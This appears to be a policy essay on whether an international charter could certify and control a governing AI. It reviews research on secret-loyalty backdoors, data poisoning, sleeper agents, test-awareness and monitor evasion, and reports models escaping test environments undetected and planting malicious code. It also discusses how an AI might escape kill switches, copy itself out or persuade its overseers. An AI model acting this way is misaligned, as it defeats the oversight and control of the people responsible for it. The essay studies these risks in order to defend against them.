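Developers guard their training methods closely. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but before publication Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic said was to avoid helping other developers. Under a charter, some inspectors would work for a rival government, so a company would want to keep this kind of evidence from the inspectors themselves.

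Competitors have accepted a common inspector before. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, though all four are American and took part voluntarily. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so they could help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. A charter could meet the last objection by making access a legal duty, but it would not create more qualified inspectors. Members should treat a withheld dataset as a failed inspection, even if there is a good commercial reason for withholding it.

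### The search for hidden loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of one person, company or government while otherwise behaving normally. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built such models to see whether auditors could catch them. They trained three small versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to encourage extreme acts, such as sabotage, when a user's views suggested that the act would help a particular politician. The models did so in about 70 percent of the relevant conversations, compared with at most 1 percent when the act would have helped a different politician.

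The auditors could question the models but not look inside them. They found nothing with five standard techniques, even when they knew what kind of conversation triggered the behaviour. When they knew which politician the model served, the best technique exposed the loyalty in 17 percent of attempts. That rate is useful because an auditor can ask thousands of times. But when only about 3 percent of the training data was harmful, thirty direct questions about that politician still revealed nothing.

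Inspectors under a charter could test the system for loyalty to each party on a short list of suspects, starting with the governments that took part in the training. They would more easily miss loyalty to a company's chief executive or to an earlier AI that helped with the training.

Access to the training data helps a great deal. Lamerton and Roger had another AI rate samples of 100 conversations from the data, and the AI picked out harmful examples even at the 3 percent level, though less precisely. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), four teams looked for a goal that researchers had planted in a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which had neither, did not.

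But sampling would not be enough for a governing AI. Earlier research found that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a simple hidden trigger in a model, even a fairly large one. If a saboteur hid 250 among a billion documents, a random sample of a million would have only a 22 percent chance of including any. Each bloc would therefore need to screen all the data with its own tools. It would then need to make sure nobody trained the system further before the members recorded its fingerprint.

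### Tests by each member's own experts

*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a treaty limiting AI capabilities would above all need claims about those capabilities that third parties can verify, and a shared authority to evaluate them. Britain's AI Security Institute already cooperates on this kind of work with Germany and Australia, which are allies, but rivals would probably want to run their own tests and keep the questions secret so that nobody could train the system to pass them. The best result would be consistent behaviour on every member's tests and in every language, and a system that treated Chinese and American testers differently would fail.

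Even a perfect score could mislead if the system knew it was in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several of the properties overseers rely on are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives these figures:

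- In a test before its release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs.
- Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning learns nothing from steps the model doesn't write down.
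- When Mythos 5.2 tried to get out of a weakly protected test environment, 45 percent of its attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. The figure for earlier models was below 15 percent. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and the model still refused to try in 64 percent of runs.

The 96 percent figure does not show that the model behaved well because it suspected a test. But suppose a misaligned system misbehaves only when it does not suspect one. If it fails to suspect a test in 4 percent of runs, 100 tests have a 98 percent chance of catching it at least once. If a more perceptive system fails to suspect a test in only one run in 10,000, that chance falls to about 1 percent. Members could run many more tests, but a superintelligence might recognise all of them.

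A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project during an AISI exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports simulations that replayed the situation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other developers. A governing AI might therefore not follow its model specification even if it could recite it perfectly.

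Alignment training does not always carry over to new situations. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training that targeted it sometimes taught the models to hide it better. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would arise by accident. But a saboteur would also plant it deliberately, and taking power would change a governing AI's situation much more than a different year in the prompt.

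### Certifying a far more capable system

The most developed safety arguments for current models come from their makers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about the danger of misalignment. One is that the company's models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly. Another is that severe misalignment of a kind nobody has noticed is very unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models.

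Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

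The main reason for that reassuring conclusion would not apply to a superintelligence, which would almost certainly be able to act covertly. Experience with much weaker models would also provide little evidence about it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

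A charter requirement that inspectors "verify" the system's alignment would not help much. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She wants evaluators to produce and publish much more evidence before anyone sets standards. Without that evidence, Chinese and American inspectors could look at the same results and disagree in good faith about whether the system had passed. Members could perhaps use present methods to certify an AI about as capable as today's for a limited job. To certify a superintelligence, they would probably need a reliable way to read its goals from its weights, which nobody has.

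### Granting powers in stages

Scher and colleagues recommend building up to their ban in stages, starting with transparency and confidence building, because past arms control agreements developed that way. A charter could hand over power in a similar way, with a vote before each stage:

| Stage | What the AI does | Evidence for going on | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed site | Answers test cases only | Fingerprints match, and it passes every member's tests | It treats members differently or tries to get out |
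| Shadow rulings | Rules on real disputes that a human panel decides | Experts accept its reasons where it disagrees with the panel | Its mistakes tend to favour one member |
| Advice | Reports suspected violations | Inspectors confirm its reports on the ground | It misses fake violations that members set up to test it |
| Binding rulings | Issues orders that national officials carry out | It accepts court reversals and shutdown drills | It delays a drill or seeks access it doesn't need |
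| Direct enforcement | Shuts down chips itself | Nothing further, as this is the last stage | Members may notice a failure but be unable to act on it |

The vote before direct enforcement is the one that really switches the system on, because until then members can still ignore the AI. Each member's inspectors could sign the system's fingerprint cryptographically, and the datacentres would run only weights whose fingerprint had enough signatures. If developers later improved the system, its fingerprint would change and it would have to go back to the sealed site.

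The stages would probably expose incompetence and clumsy bias, but they would be much worse at exposing a patient system with goals of its own. An AI that is still weak has good reason to behave well until it is strong enough to do as it likes, a danger Bostrom called the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence*. An aligned system and a patient misaligned one would produce the same record through the first four stages, so the members could not base the last vote on that record alone. Unless they had another way to inspect the system's goals, they would do better to leave the system at the fourth stage.

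### Safeguards against seizure by one member

The kill switches and encrypted weights in Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project would mainly be there to stop the United States from taking full control once AGI exists. The plan would also spread the datacentres among the founding members, with half of them in the United States, so that no member could seize them all. But the American half could probably run the system alone, so the other founders would still need the kill switches. The switches would work only if the country hosting a datacentre could not disconnect them.

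Unlocking the weights would take six of the nine founders, if dividing control this way proves technically feasible. Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Suppose the key is 5, and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. Someone draws the line y = 5 + 3x and gives each country one point on it: (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Any two countries can combine their points to draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 5, but one country can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. A real system requiring six of nine countries would use a curve that takes six points to determine, and its numbers would be enormous.

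This protects the weights in storage, but datacentres have to decrypt them to run the system, and somebody who has tampered with a chip might then copy them. Aarne and Petrie suggest building each chip with two security processors, one from each rival bloc, which would lock the chip if their outputs differed. A hidden flaw in one processor would then be of little use without a matching flaw in the other. Such chips could also block unapproved weights or large secret training runs.

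Inspectors would also take apart about one in every thousand finished chips. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 chips, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one of them. That is a reasonable defence against a secret training run, which needs many altered chips. But stealing the model might take only one altered chip, and the inspectors would have a 0.1 percent chance of picking it.

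All these safeguards work much better against a government than against the AI. It might copy itself to computers outside the members' control, where neither the divided key nor the switches would work. It might find a flaw in the chips that both blocs had missed. It might also persuade the people who hold the switches that stopping it would be a mistake.

### Whether members should be able to stop it

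Suppose the AI orders the United States to close a datacentre that is training an illegal model. If the American government can stop the AI by itself, it can escape the order. China would know this before signing, so the charter would do little to reassure it. Requiring several states to act together makes escape harder, but any group large enough to stop the AI could still ignore its orders.

If the members can't stop the AI, they can't escape its orders, and the commitment problem between them largely disappears. But every limit in the charter would then depend on the AI's alignment, which METR's reviewers could not confidently establish even for models that people can still switch off.

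One compromise would let any member stop the AI at any time, but the same signal would lock every member's large training clusters until the members voted to restart. A government that feared the AI could then stop it without giving its rivals an advantage. Stopping the AI wouldn't help a government finish an illegal training run, because its own chips would lock too. The compromise would fail if a state had a secret stock of uncontrolled chips or if the AI had found a way around the switch.

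It also assumes that the chips can enforce the limits on training without the AI. If they can, the AI's remaining work is mostly finding secret projects and settling disputes. Human inspectors with much weaker AI tools could do at least part of that work, so a state that trusted the chips would have good reason to propose a treaty without a governing AI.
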